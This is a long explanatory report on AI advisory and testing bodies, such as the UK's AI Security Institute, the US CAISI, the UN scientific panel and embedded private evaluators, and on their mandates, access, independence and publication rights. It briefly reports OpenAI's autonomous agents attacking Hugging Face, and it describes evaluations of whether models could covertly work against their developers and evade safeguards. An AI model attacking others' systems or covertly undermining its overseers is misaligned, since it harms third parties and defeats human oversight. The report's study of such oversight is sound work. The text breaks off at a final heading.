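# Advisory technical bodies on AI: their mandates, their influence, and when their findings bind

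## What advisory technical bodies are and whom they advise

An advisory technical body is a group of experts or testers that produces findings for a decision-maker and has no power to make or enforce rules. A finding is a statement of technical fact or risk, such as a test result or an assessment of published evidence. The recipient (a regulator, minister or international forum) decides what to do about it. Since 2023, governments have set up several such bodies for artificial intelligence, mostly to test the most capable models and report what those models can do.

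The best known advisory technical body on AI is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which began in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. The UK government's founding paper for it, *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), states that it "is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation". It would not certify any system as safe or be responsible for release decisions. If the institute finds that a model is dangerous, it can only report this to others.

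### Neighbours and kinds

A regulator can order, forbid and punish. The EU's AI Office, the part of the European Commission that enforces the AI Act, does all this and also evaluates models. The think tank CFG, in *The global AI safety institute network, explained* (2024), called it an outlier among the new institutes for that reason.

Standards organisations are harder to distinguish from advisory bodies. They write texts that many firms can follow repeatedly, while an advisory body reports on a particular model or risk. But the US counterpart of AISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), sits inside NIST, the Commerce Department's standards agency, and helps industry write voluntary standards. *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, lists standards as one of the earliest institutes' three core functions, alongside research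 and cooperation. It also reports the complaint that the institutes duplicate existing standards bodies.

A lobby may employ good engineers and have its facts right, but it argues for an outcome it has already chosen. It also has no mandate, the document in which a decision-maker sets a body's tasks and powers. ControlAI, for example, is a campaign group that wants Britain to turn AISI into a regulator that can enforce safety standards on the most advanced models. A company's own test team often has the best access to a model, but it answers to the firm that sells the model. In September 2026, six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a page of voluntary commitments. According to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders, And Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026), the accord treats the internal safety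 team and the independent external check as separate layers.

Four kinds of advisory technical body matter for AI. One kind is the national AI safety institute, a government body that tests advanced models and researches their risks, whatever its official name. IAPS describes the institutes in Britain, the United States and Japan as a "first wave" of technical government bodies that focus on the safety of advanced AI and have no regulatory powers.

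A law creates a statutory expert panel and can also specify what happens after the panel gives advice. The EU's Scientific Panel, for instance, can formally warn the AI Office about a model by issuing a qualified alert.

International scientific panels mostly review existing research instead of running tests. The countries at the 2023 Bletchley summit agreed to a report reviewing research on advanced AI, with the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairing the writing group. The UK government promised that the report would summarise evidence and make no policy recommendations. The United Nations now also has a scientific panel on AI.

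Private evaluators are firms and nonprofits such as Apollo Research and METR. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) places Apollo in a cluster of organisations that grew up around AISI and the Bletchley summit. The developer is often the first to read a private evaluator's results, so these organisations count as advisory technical bodies only when a public decision-maker relies on their findings.

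### From Bletchley to 2026

AISI grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, a small team that the British government had assembled earlier in 2023. On 2 November, at the Bletchley Park summit on AI safety, the government made the team permanent (UK government, *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute*, 2023). Markson (2023), in *Government AI taskforce to become an institute*, reported that the institute took on the taskforce's safety research and testing, while the ministry kept the search for public-sector uses of AI and the strengthening of British capabilities as policy functions.

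The United States announced its own institute the same month, and Japan followed in February 2024 (Iyer, 2024, *From Safety to Innovation*). In November 2024, institutes and offices from nine countries and the European Commission met in San Francisco to launch the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In their mission statement (2024), the members described themselves as "technical organisations" that help governments understand risks and suggest solutions.

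On 14 February 2025 Britain's technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said in the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* (2025) that its work "won't change", which is only partly right. Under the same announcement, the institute gained a new team on criminal misuse and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech, whereas the 2023 paper had listed biased outputs among the things to evaluate.

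The US announced its change in June 2025, in sharper language. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), Lutnick complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. The renamed center, CAISI, would make voluntary agreements with developers and test for "demonstrable risks" in areas such as cybersecurity and biosecurity. It would also represent US interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" abroad, a task closer to trade negotiation than to laboratory testing. In December 2025 the international network also changed its name, becoming the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* (2025).

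During 2026 both national institutes moved closer to the head of their government. In July the British prime minister transferred AISI and responsibility for AI strategy to the Cabinet Office, as the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026) sets out. In an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House* (2026), two former officials said that officials at the American center had been asked to report informally to a White House office. By then the center had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Its budget was $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's. It had also been renamed again, as the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), after President Trump ordered federal agencies in September to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence"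 in their official communications.

### Why the testers do not write the rules

The 2023 British paper makes a good case for a public tester. Companies' own safety research followed no common standard, outsiders could not verify the results, and only governments held the secret knowledge needed for some national-security tests. These reasons don't explain why the tester should lack regulatory powers. ABC News points out that the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, by contrast, crash-tests cars, publishes the data and also sets the national standards.

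The UK government argued that it could not regulate AI well until it understood the technology better, so it would gather evidence first and use it to inform later rules.

The need for access also helps explain why AISI advises rather than regulates. Anyone can buy a car and crash it, but an unreleased AI model is in the hands of one company, and AISI has no legal power to demand it. An institute that depends on goodwill has reason not to look like an enforcer. CFG suspected that the AI Office would struggle to win developers' trust while also enforcing the law against them. But closeness to developers raises fears of "regulatory capture", as Iyer notes, in which the body starts to serve the industry it examines. The access argument would also lose most of its force if a law obliged companies to hand over their models.

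The argument that would still hold under such a law is about who may decide how much risk a country should accept. A test can measure how often a model completes a cyberattack, but not whether that risk is acceptable. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) assigns that decision to a government accountable to Parliament. The committee wants legal powers of access to models but would keep testing separate from enforcement. Under its plan, as summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security Bill* (2026), AISI would supply evidence, ministers would set the limits, and a new regulator would enforce them.

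### From a measurement to an effect

In a hypothetical case, a company plans to release a model called Kestrel in six weeks. A national institute gives Kestrel ten attempts at breaking into a simulated corporate network, and it succeeds in four (the measurement). The institute writes that Kestrel can attack a network of this type without human help (the finding). Officials recommend that only vetted customers get the model at first (the advice). A minister agrees and asks the company to delay the general release (the decision). The company does so, and network operators gain two months to repair their systems (the effect).

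The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) may never get the model it is meant to test. Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1 on 1 September 2026 without giving AISI a pre-release test, according to ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models from UK's AI Security Institute* (2026). Reports emerged later that month that the White House had asked Anthropic and OpenAI to keep new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the interruption at 17 days, which would be about 40% of the time available for a model six weeks from release.

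If the test does go ahead, its result depends on its settings. AISI estimates the length of the cybersecurity tasks a model can complete on its own, measured by how long they would take a human expert. It capped each task at 2.5 million tokens, the small chunks of text that a model reads and writes, for these estimates. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 came close to a 100% success rate on the longest tasks even with this cap. AISI's researchers said that without it, success rates would rise so high that they could no longer calculate the estimate reliably. Small samples also make results less certain. Four successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 17% to 69%, using the usual 95% confidence interval.

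Caveats tend to get lost when a measurement is written up as a finding. "Succeeded in four of ten attempts on a simulated network" easily becomes "can hack companies". AISI warned that its own results do not show how models would perform against defended business systems, and the Kestrel test would need the same warning. Published findings can also omit which model was tested. Raconteur's *Inside the UK's AI Security Institute* counted detailed published evaluations of only two models, compared with 22 that AISI had tested and reported on without naming them. A buyer can do little with a report that an unnamed model failed. In the United States, critics quoted by ABC News fear that findings could be "altered or muted" to please the industry.

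Advice requires a value judgement as well as a finding, and the testers may decline to make one. CIR Magazine's *AI safeguards 'improving' as systems advance* (2025) reported AISI as saying that its survey of frontier models was not meant to make policy recommendations. The UK government's *AI Security Institute Frontier AI Trends Report factsheet* said the government would use the survey to inform policy decisions. Ministry officials therefore have to work out what the findings imply for policy, which is not obvious. Kestrel's four successes could equally support a delay or giving the model to network defenders at once, so that they find the vulnerabilities first.

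Good advice may not reach the people making the decision. In July 2026 the White House launched Gold Eagle, a scheme to coordinate reports of software vulnerabilities across federal agencies. NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months* (2026) noted that the participants included the Commerce Department but not CAISI, the department's AI testing center.

Even a favourable decision may have no effect. If Kestrel's developer thinks its safeguards are adequate, a minister without legal powers can only ask again. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee points out that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee action when public and company safety assessments differ. If the company has already published the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), anyone may have a copy and a delay achieves nothing.

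### Five relations between a finding and a decision

The force of a finding depends on what the recipient must do in response. There are five possibilities, which one example can illustrate. An engineer inspects a block of flats and reports that its balconies cannot safely hold more than four people.

1. The recipient may ignore the finding. The owner ordered the inspection out of caution and can put the report in a drawer.
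2. The recipient must answer it. The residents' association has a rule that the owner must reply in writing within a month, with reasons if the answer is no.
3. The finding binds the recipient unless the recipient rejects it. Under a stricter rule, the limit of four applies from the first of next month unless the residents vote it down.
4. The finding binds because a law refers to it. The town's building code obliges owners to observe whatever load limit a licensed engineer has set.
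5. The finding binds in practice, through the cost of ignoring it. No rule mentions the report, but the insurer has read it and refuses to cover the building until the owner limits the load.

The second and third relations differ in what happens when the advised party does nothing. Under the second, an owner who does nothing has broken a rule, but the balconies stay as they were. Under the third, the limit takes effect unless someone gathers the votes to stop it and takes the blame for doing so. Under the fourth, the engineer still has no power to legislate. The council made the law and chose to let the engineer supply the figure in it.

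The fifth relation is legally the same as the first. The owner is free to ignore the report, but the consequences of doing so are too serious. AISI's findings are non-binding, according to Raconteur, so they start in the first relation, but for some organizations they may move to the fifth. The same article says that after AISI's tests, firms in finance and health care can no longer leave security to trusted suppliers. Courts and customers may also make findings harder to ignore. *What's In A Name?* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, observes that voluntary commitments such as the White House accord can over time shape what counts as reasonable conduct, even for companies that never signed. A minister could therefore be free to disregard the Kestrel finding, while a bank about to buy the model could not do so without consequences.

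## What a mandate sets: questions, access, independence and publication

How far a minister should trust the Kestrel finding depends on terms set before the test began: which questions the testers could ask, what they could see, who could dismiss them and what they could publish. A government body's terms come from a statute, a ministerial direction or a founding paper, while a private evaluator's come from a contract, usually with the company that built the model.

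### Legal basis

CAISI operates under instructions from the commerce secretary, which are easier to change than a statute, and its access to models depends on voluntary agreements. The first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, date from August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft and xAI*. Agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI brought the total to five in May 2026. The first two remained in place after the change of president, but by then CAISI had renegotiated them to match the secretary's directives and President Trump's AI Action Plan, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

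Britain's AISI has no basis in statute either, so ministers could rename it, narrow its work and move it to the Cabinet Office without an Act of Parliament. A government that lost interest could close it the same way.

South Korea's AI Safety Institute opened in November 2024 inside ETRI, a public electronics research institute. It gained a statutory basis when the country's AI Basic Act took effect in January 2026. The Act lists the institute's tasks, including analysing risks and developing evaluation methods, and only the legislature can change that list. But the Act gives the institute limited protection, because it allows the science minister to run such a body but does not require it. The institute also has no power under the Act to compel anyone. Developers of the systems trained with the most computing power must manage those systems' risks and report on them to the ministry rather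 than the institute. The ministry can also demand documents and investigate.

A private evaluator's contract binds both sides only until it expires, and the developer need not offer another. Two sets of contracts from late 2026 show how much the terms can vary. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that it had given staff of the nonprofit METR access close to that of its own employees. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a lab that studies the internal workings of models) to serve as "embedded assessors", outsiders who work inside the company for a time.

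| | CAISI | UK AISI | South Korea's institute | Private evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | No statute; agreements with five developers | No statute; a unit of the Cabinet Office | AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026 | Contract with the developer |
| Who can change the terms | The commerce secretary; for the agreements, the developers too | The prime minister and other ministers | The legislature for the tasks; the science minister for day-to-day operation | The developer and the evaluator together |
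| Access to models | Voluntary; more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 | Voluntary; no power to demand a model | No power of its own to demand a model | Whatever the contract allows |
| Host | NIST | Cabinet Office | ETRI | For embedded work, the company under assessment |
| Funding | Government, $10 million a year | Government, about eight times CAISI's budget | Government | Varies: donations, or fees from the developer |

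### Scope, and who sets the questions

Testers can answer a question correctly and still miss the risk that matters, because their mandate directed them to other questions. CAISI's agreements concentrate on national security, and NIST says one of their purposes is to give government a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". That is reasonable for a commerce department to want to know, but it is of little help to a hospital that wants to know whether a model gives worse answers about some patients than about others.

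*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, describes how OpenAI's contracts divide the work among the assessors. Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would detect this. METR will look for misaligned behaviour, meaning conduct the developer did not intend, in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards). Transluce will judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests. Goodfire will use its tools to monitor training, mainly for the benefit of OpenAI's researchers. Thezvi thinks this looks "a lot like" contract work.

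METR can set its own priorities and follow up whatever it finds within the one training run it is assessing. But OpenAI chose the run and acknowledged in a footnote that METR had proposed a much broader survey. The choice is defensible, since the largest run is a likely place for new kinds of failure to appear, but it leaves out smaller runs and the everyday decisions of OpenAI's staff. None of the four assessors will check whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which thezvi considers the main job of an embedded evaluator.

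Duration also limits the questions an assessor can answer. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, recommends continuous assessments with detailed public reports at least every quarter. The risks it addresses depend on how developers use and govern models internally, which changes over time. Transluce's first assessment will last six weeks and Apollo's four months. In that time an assessor can judge the safeguards in place, but not whether they will remain in place afterwards.

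### Access to models, documents and people

The version of the model that a tester can access affects what the tester can learn. Suppose Kestrel's developer provides the model with all its safeguards on, and it refuses to attack the simulated network. The tester learns that the safeguards worked on that occasion, but not whether Kestrel could carry out the attack if somebody got round them. To measure ability, the tester needs a version that does not refuse. NIST reports that developers frequently give CAISI models with reduced or removed safeguards, and that its agreements also allow tests in classified settings. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, about two a month since the first agreements. Some were of models that were still unreleased.

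Private evaluators often get less access. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) reports that outside evaluators often have limited access to models, limited information and little time, which can make their results less reliable. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for "appropriate" access but does not specify what that means.

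A shortage of time led the investigators of the Hugging Face incident to delegate much of their analysis to AI agents. In July 2026 OpenAI's autonomous agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Two METR researchers and one from another nonprofit then examined OpenAI's part in it. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they first had two days on site, which return visits extended to six. They used the agents because there was so much material, and conceded in their report that such agents have "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers". The three had at most 18 working days on site between them, while Apollo's team of six would have roughly 500 working days if all of them worked full time for the four months.

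Access to documents and conversations matters at least as much as time. METR's six people at Anthropic have company computers, office space and internal tools equivalent to those of the company's own risk teams. According to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026), Anthropic's employees may share information with them as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risk. Customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture are excluded.

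OpenAI's terms are more restrictive. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September that independent evaluators would have "employee-like access", but Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to that. Transluce's staff will see a handful of models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, along with the models' raw written reasoning and many transcripts. They can ask for more, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will publish what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected its conclusions.

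Critics were most troubled by the limits on assessors' conversations with employees. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, as saying that only two of the assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo may speak freely only to staff whom OpenAI has approved in advance. If anyone else approaches its team, Apollo must bring OpenAI in before the conversation becomes substantive. Under those terms, an engineer is unlikely to raise a problem that management would prefer to keep quiet. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more people, that no standards for embedded assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

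### Appointment, money and conflicts of interest

Collin Burns was director of CAISI for four days before the administration removed him over his ties to Anthropic. The concern was legitimate because Anthropic is one of the five developers whose models CAISI tests, and a director with an interest in the company could soften findings about it or judge its rivals more harshly. Even a scrupulous director with those ties would have had trouble convincing Anthropic's competitors that they were being treated equally.

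But people who know how to test the most capable models often learned to do so at the companies that build them, so a rule that excludes everyone with such ties would leave a testing body with few candidates. A director can instead sell shares, disclose past employment, or leave decisions about a former employer to a deputy. Relying on a deputy works less well at CAISI than it would at a body that tests hundreds of companies, because Anthropic is one of the centre's five partners, and a director who stays out of its tests misses a large share of the work.

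The speed of Burns's removal over a conflict of interest also matters, because no statute fixes the term of CAISI's director or limits the grounds for dismissal. A director could be removed in the same way over an unwelcome finding. A selection procedure set in law gives some protection, and the EU has written one for its Scientific Panel.

When a private evaluator assesses a company, the company has a say in who does the work. OpenAI must approve each member of the embedded Transluce team and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. The Indian Express' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that, according to sources who spoke to Reuters, the companies were also discussing a ban on working inside two labs at once. The ban would make it harder for trade secrets to pass between labs, but it would also stop an evaluator from comparing labs'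 practices first-hand and make it more dependent on the one company that had let it in.

Funding raises a similar problem. METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, though companies have given it free use of their models. Transluce takes no payment from OpenAI, which covers the computing costs and supplies devices and desks. By contrast, Anthropic will pay the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, is to evaluate its models, though Anthropic has said that pooled or government funding would be better (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of work over five years.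 Anthropic's share would average at least $200 million a year, or twenty times CAISI's budget.

An evaluator that takes a developer's fees does not necessarily depend on them. Accenture is a large company with many other clients and could do without Anthropic's fees. Its conflict of interest may instead be that it helps businesses and governments deploy AI, and can sell more of that work when they trust the models. METR takes no fee, but much of its work would be impossible if developers refused it access.

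### Independence from government, industry and the host

Describing a body as "independent" is incomplete without specifying from whom, because a body can be free of one pressure and very exposed to another. Most AI testing bodies are in this position.

A tester is independent of government if ministers cannot choose its results or punish it for them. CAISI and AISI are both part of the executive, so they have little independence, while private evaluators have much more. CAISI's reported informal line to the White House suggests that it is even less independent than its formal position implies. International panels try to secure independence through their members. Those on the UN's scientific panel on AI, for example, serve in a personal capacity.

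Independence from industry is both financial and practical. Taxpayers fund AISI and CAISI, so no developer can cut their budgets, but a developer can decline to give them access to its next model. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess and should not depend on it financially or operationally. No embedded evaluator fully meets the operational requirement, because it works on the company's premises with the company's equipment.

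A body's host organisation can affect how much others trust its findings. CAISI's host, NIST, has a reputation for careful measurement, which lends weight to the centre's results. But NIST's parent department promotes American business, and it has designated CAISI as industry's "primary point of contact" within the government. A developer might welcome a tester that is also its advocate in Washington. A foreign regulator reading CAISI's report on a Chinese or European model would want to know whether the staff were measuring the model or promoting American industry.

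An evaluator that depends on a company's cooperation can still reach accurate and critical findings. METR needed Anthropic's cooperation to study how far AI is speeding up the company's research, and it still concluded that Anthropic's public risk report "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring", as KSL reports. But an evaluator that expects to need the same company next year may soften its wording or leave a line of inquiry alone, and the public would see no trace of it. Companies also choose whom they invite, so the evidence may include nothing from the evaluators they trusted least.

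### The right to publish

A developer can control an evaluator's report by requiring that it approve the text before publication, deleting passages, or delaying the release. Without full freedom to publish, the evaluator's main protection is the right to tell readers when the developer has done any of these things.

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for evaluators who could publish their key findings "without editorial control". Sources told Reuters, in a report carried by The Indian Express, that as of 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict editorial control in their negotiations. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI denied seeking approval over the full text of reports.

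By 15 October Anthropic had agreed that it could not veto METR's findings on risks, incidents or company practices. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that Anthropic can require deletions only in narrowly defined categories, and that METR can publicly dispute a deletion as long as it does not reveal the deleted information. These terms apply to the highest of three tiers, where METR is the only evaluator. Evaluators in the middle tier receive less information but can also publish without approval. Those in the lowest tier, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, carry out narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

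According to OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, the company's four assessors publish their own reports, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays. A delay is sensible when a report describes a weakness that attackers could exploit before engineers repair it, but it can also make a finding useless. If Kestrel's developer held back a report for a month, a minister would have two of the six weeks left to act.

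Apollo's terms are the most detailed. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can then explain how the deletion affects its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls such permissions "meta-transparency" rights and treats them as essential to the agreement. Apollo can publish what an approved engineer tells it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it another way. If an engineer says that a monitoring system was switched off for a week, for example, Apollo needs either OpenAI's confirmation or other evidence, such as system logs. If OpenAI refuses to confirm, Apollo can report the refusal. The rule guards against gossip, since engineers can be wrong about systems they do not run, but it also lets OpenAI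 decide whether Apollo can publish information that only OpenAI's employees know.

Transluce has accepted a stricter restriction, under which it may examine at least one internal-only model but may publish nothing about it. GovAI argues that one of the main reasons for putting evaluators inside companies is that some risks arise from what developers do internally, which outside tests can't reach. For internal-only models, the public will have to rely on a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which receives Transluce's complete report.

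Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired, after a dispute over sharing information with outside evaluators, objected that the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants. They are not neutral, but they know the subject well. Mother Jones goes further and suggests that the assessors do not look independent at all. That is too sweeping, because OpenAI holds most of the power over access but not full control. Apollo was able to say publicly which questions it could not answer.

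The value of such disclosures depends on what remains in the report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers a section of the August risk report. METR wrote it under older terms that let Anthropic veto publication or redact anything, but Anthropic redacted nothing and the conclusions did not change. METR saw far more of the company's internal data for its November report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could state its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

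The difference is probably due to the material. The earlier review was light and drew on a single internal document. The November assessment covered what makes Anthropic's research faster, which is close to the most valuable thing a rival could learn. In KSL's account, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish conceded that the redactions make METR's work harder to check, but argued that publication could give others "a road map" for going faster. He also said that this assessment was separate from the new embedded programme. The assessment's terms let Anthropic redact any non-public information, whereas the October terms confine redactions to narrow categories. It is unclear whether the narrower terms would have kept much of the evidence from being redacted, because Anthropic names training information as an example of what it considers commercially sensitive.

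### Credibility, relevance and legitimacy

In 2003 David Cash and colleagues published *Knowledge systems for sustainable development*, a study of how scientific advice on matters such as farming, water and air pollution had influenced decisions. They argued that advice is likely to be effective when the people concerned see it as credible, relevant and legitimate. Advice is credible when its evidence and arguments are technically sound. It is relevant (the study's word is "salient") when it answers a decision-maker's question in time to be useful. It is legitimate when the people it affects believe the advisers were unbiased and treated their interests and values fairly.

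Cash and colleagues found that efforts to strengthen one of these qualities usually weaken another. Their evidence came from case studies, so it cannot be used to predict how large the loss will be in any given case, but the terms of AI mandates contain many examples of this trade-off.

Deeper access gives evaluators more confidence in their own work, but it can make that work seem less legitimate to everyone else. METR learned more about Anthropic's research in 11 weeks of work with its internal data than it could have from outside. However, outsiders cannot see the best evidence in METR's report, and the people who wrote it needed Anthropic's permission for their access. A tester who bought Kestrel like any other customer would avoid this suspicion but learn much less.

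An advisory body's work is more relevant when it sits close to ministers. In the Cabinet Office, AISI's staff have a better chance of learning which decisions are coming and what ministers need to know. But if those ministers are also seeking investment from a developer, a reassuring report from a body so close to them will convince fewer people.

Removing Burns increased legitimacy but reduced credibility, assuming he knew more about frontier models than an untainted candidate would have. There is also a trade-off between speed and soundness. The Hugging Face investigators spent six days on site, used AI agents for much of the reading, and answered a question that people were asking that summer. A year's work would have produced a sounder report, but fewer people would have needed it.

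Cash and colleagues found that institutions did better when they were accountable to both experts and decision-makers and invested in regular communication between them, translation of technical terms, and open procedures for settling disputes. They did not conclude that advisers must pick one quality and sacrifice the others. Some AI contracts contain a version of these arrangements. Transluce can take a dispute over access or redactions to OpenAI's executives and then to the oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. But this appeal process stays within OpenAI's own institutions and involves no public body.

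### Voluntary access and statutory powers

The case for voluntary access depends on how much testers need help that would be hard to specify in law. A legal order can make a developer hand over a model and documents, but it is less effective at getting an engineer to mention that the model behaves oddly on long tasks and that the standard test misses it. It also gives the developer reason to send lawyers to every meeting. CAISI's record supports the voluntary approach. It has received unreleased models and versions with weakened safeguards without any statute, under agreements flexible enough to change as the technology does. A law passed in 2023 might have required access through the ordinary public interface and been out of date within a year or two.

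The Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research institute that studies data and AI, argues the opposite. Under a voluntary regime, the developer decides which models testers see, when they see them and with what documents. The institute therefore wants public bodies to have statutory powers to obtain models and the information needed to assess them. AISI's missed test of Claude Mythos 5.1 has since strengthened that argument. If the reports of White House pressure are right, another government can interfere even when a developer is willing to cooperate. Voluntary access also puts cooperative companies at a disadvantage, because a company that opens its models to scrutiny risks bad publicity that a more secretive rival avoids.

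Statutory powers also have limits. Britain can legislate for companies that sell models there, but an American developer could respond by selling there later or not at all. An unclear law mostly leaves disputes to the courts, as the EU code might by not defining "appropriate" access. And a right to obtain a model is of little use to a body without the staff and computers to test it.

These objections affect how the law should be written, but they are not reasons to let the developer control access. A country could require developers to provide a minimum, such as the unreleased model, a version without safeguards and their own test results, and leave deeper cooperation to agreement. Voluntary cooperation might even work better with the law behind it, because a developer has less to gain by holding out if it knows the tester can get the model anyway.

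Anthropic likens METR's team to the resident examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. Those examiners work for a public authority with a legal right to be there. The bank does not select them, cannot put certain employees off limits and cannot end the arrangement by letting a contract expire. However, their reports on individual banks are normally confidential. METR has the right to publish, which the examiners lack, but it keeps its access only for as long as Anthropic agrees.

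## What it means for an international forum to be consultative

A consultative forum is an international meeting or body in which states exchange views but cannot bind one another. A scientific panel that advises every country at once usually sends its findings to such a forum, whereas a national institute reports to ministers who can act on its findings at home. Delegates don't negotiate obligations, and nobody checks afterwards whether a government has changed its policy. The forum does provide an agenda, from which ministries learn what to prepare for, and a public record of the discussion. Some forums also give delegates a common set of facts to argue from.

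The main example of a consultative forum on AI is the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue gets its facts from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, a group of 40 experts. According to the panel's *FAQ*, the panel will not set rules or enforce standards, and the Dialogue is "not a regulatory or enforcement body".

### Forums, negotiations and treaty bodies

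In a negotiating conference, delegates bargain over a text that will bind the states that later ratify it. European governments and several others negotiated the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI this way, and it opened for signature in September 2024. A treaty body starts work once such a text exists. The convention provides for a Conference of the Parties, where member states can review how they are applying it. A treaty body's opinions may be only advisory, but a state that complains there can point to a legal commitment the other state has made. A delegate in Geneva who thought another country's AI policy reckless could criticize it, but had no such commitment to point to.

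Some bodies without legal powers still put pressure on their members. The Financial Stability Board, for example, reviews whether its members apply its standards. The Global Dialogue has no such reviews. The UN General Assembly, which created the Dialogue, can give it little force because the Assembly itself can mostly only make recommendations, unlike the Security Council, which can make decisions that states must carry out.

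### What resolution 79/325 allows

The UN General Assembly created the panel and the Dialogue together in resolution 79/325, adopted by consensus on 26 August 2025. The resolution, *Terms of reference and modalities* (2025), gives the panel 40 members, who serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. They must produce one summary report a year on the opportunities, risks and impacts of AI, and can add thematic briefs when they think them necessary. The members synthesise existing research and have no power to demand a model or a document from a company.

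The annual report has to be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", a formula familiar from climate science. For example, the panel could report that few developers let outsiders test their models before release, and describe what happened when they did, but it could not tell governments to require such tests.

The resolution also confines the panel to non-military AI. The United Nations' *Terms of Reference and Modalities* (2025), a draft from June 2025, applied this limit only to the resolution itself. The final version extends it to everything the panel and the Dialogue do. The panel can therefore assess an AI agent that breaks into a company's servers, but not an army's use of the same agent, even if the technical evidence is identical.

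The resolution imposes duties on almost no one. It uses the verb "requires" only in the paragraph on candidates for the panel, who must disclose their conflicts of interest and commit to taking part in the work. The Assembly encourages UN agencies to consider the panel's contributions. Governments don't have to reply to a report or give reasons for disregarding it, so the panel's findings start in the weakest of the five relations, where the recipient may ignore them.

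The Dialogue lasts up to two days a year and alternates between Geneva and New York. Two co-chairs, both appointed by the president of the General Assembly, choose the main topics and afterwards write their own summary, which governments don't have to agree to. For the 2027 meeting, however, the co-chairs must consult governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, which will inform a wider UN review of digital policy. These understandings fall short of a treaty, but governments will have to agree on some shared wording.

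The Dialogue has a mandate to meet only once more, while the panel's members have a three-year term, as participants pointed out in a discussion summarised in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026). Unless the Assembly renews the Dialogue, the members could spend the last 21 months of that term without the forum they were appointed to inform.

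### The vote on the members

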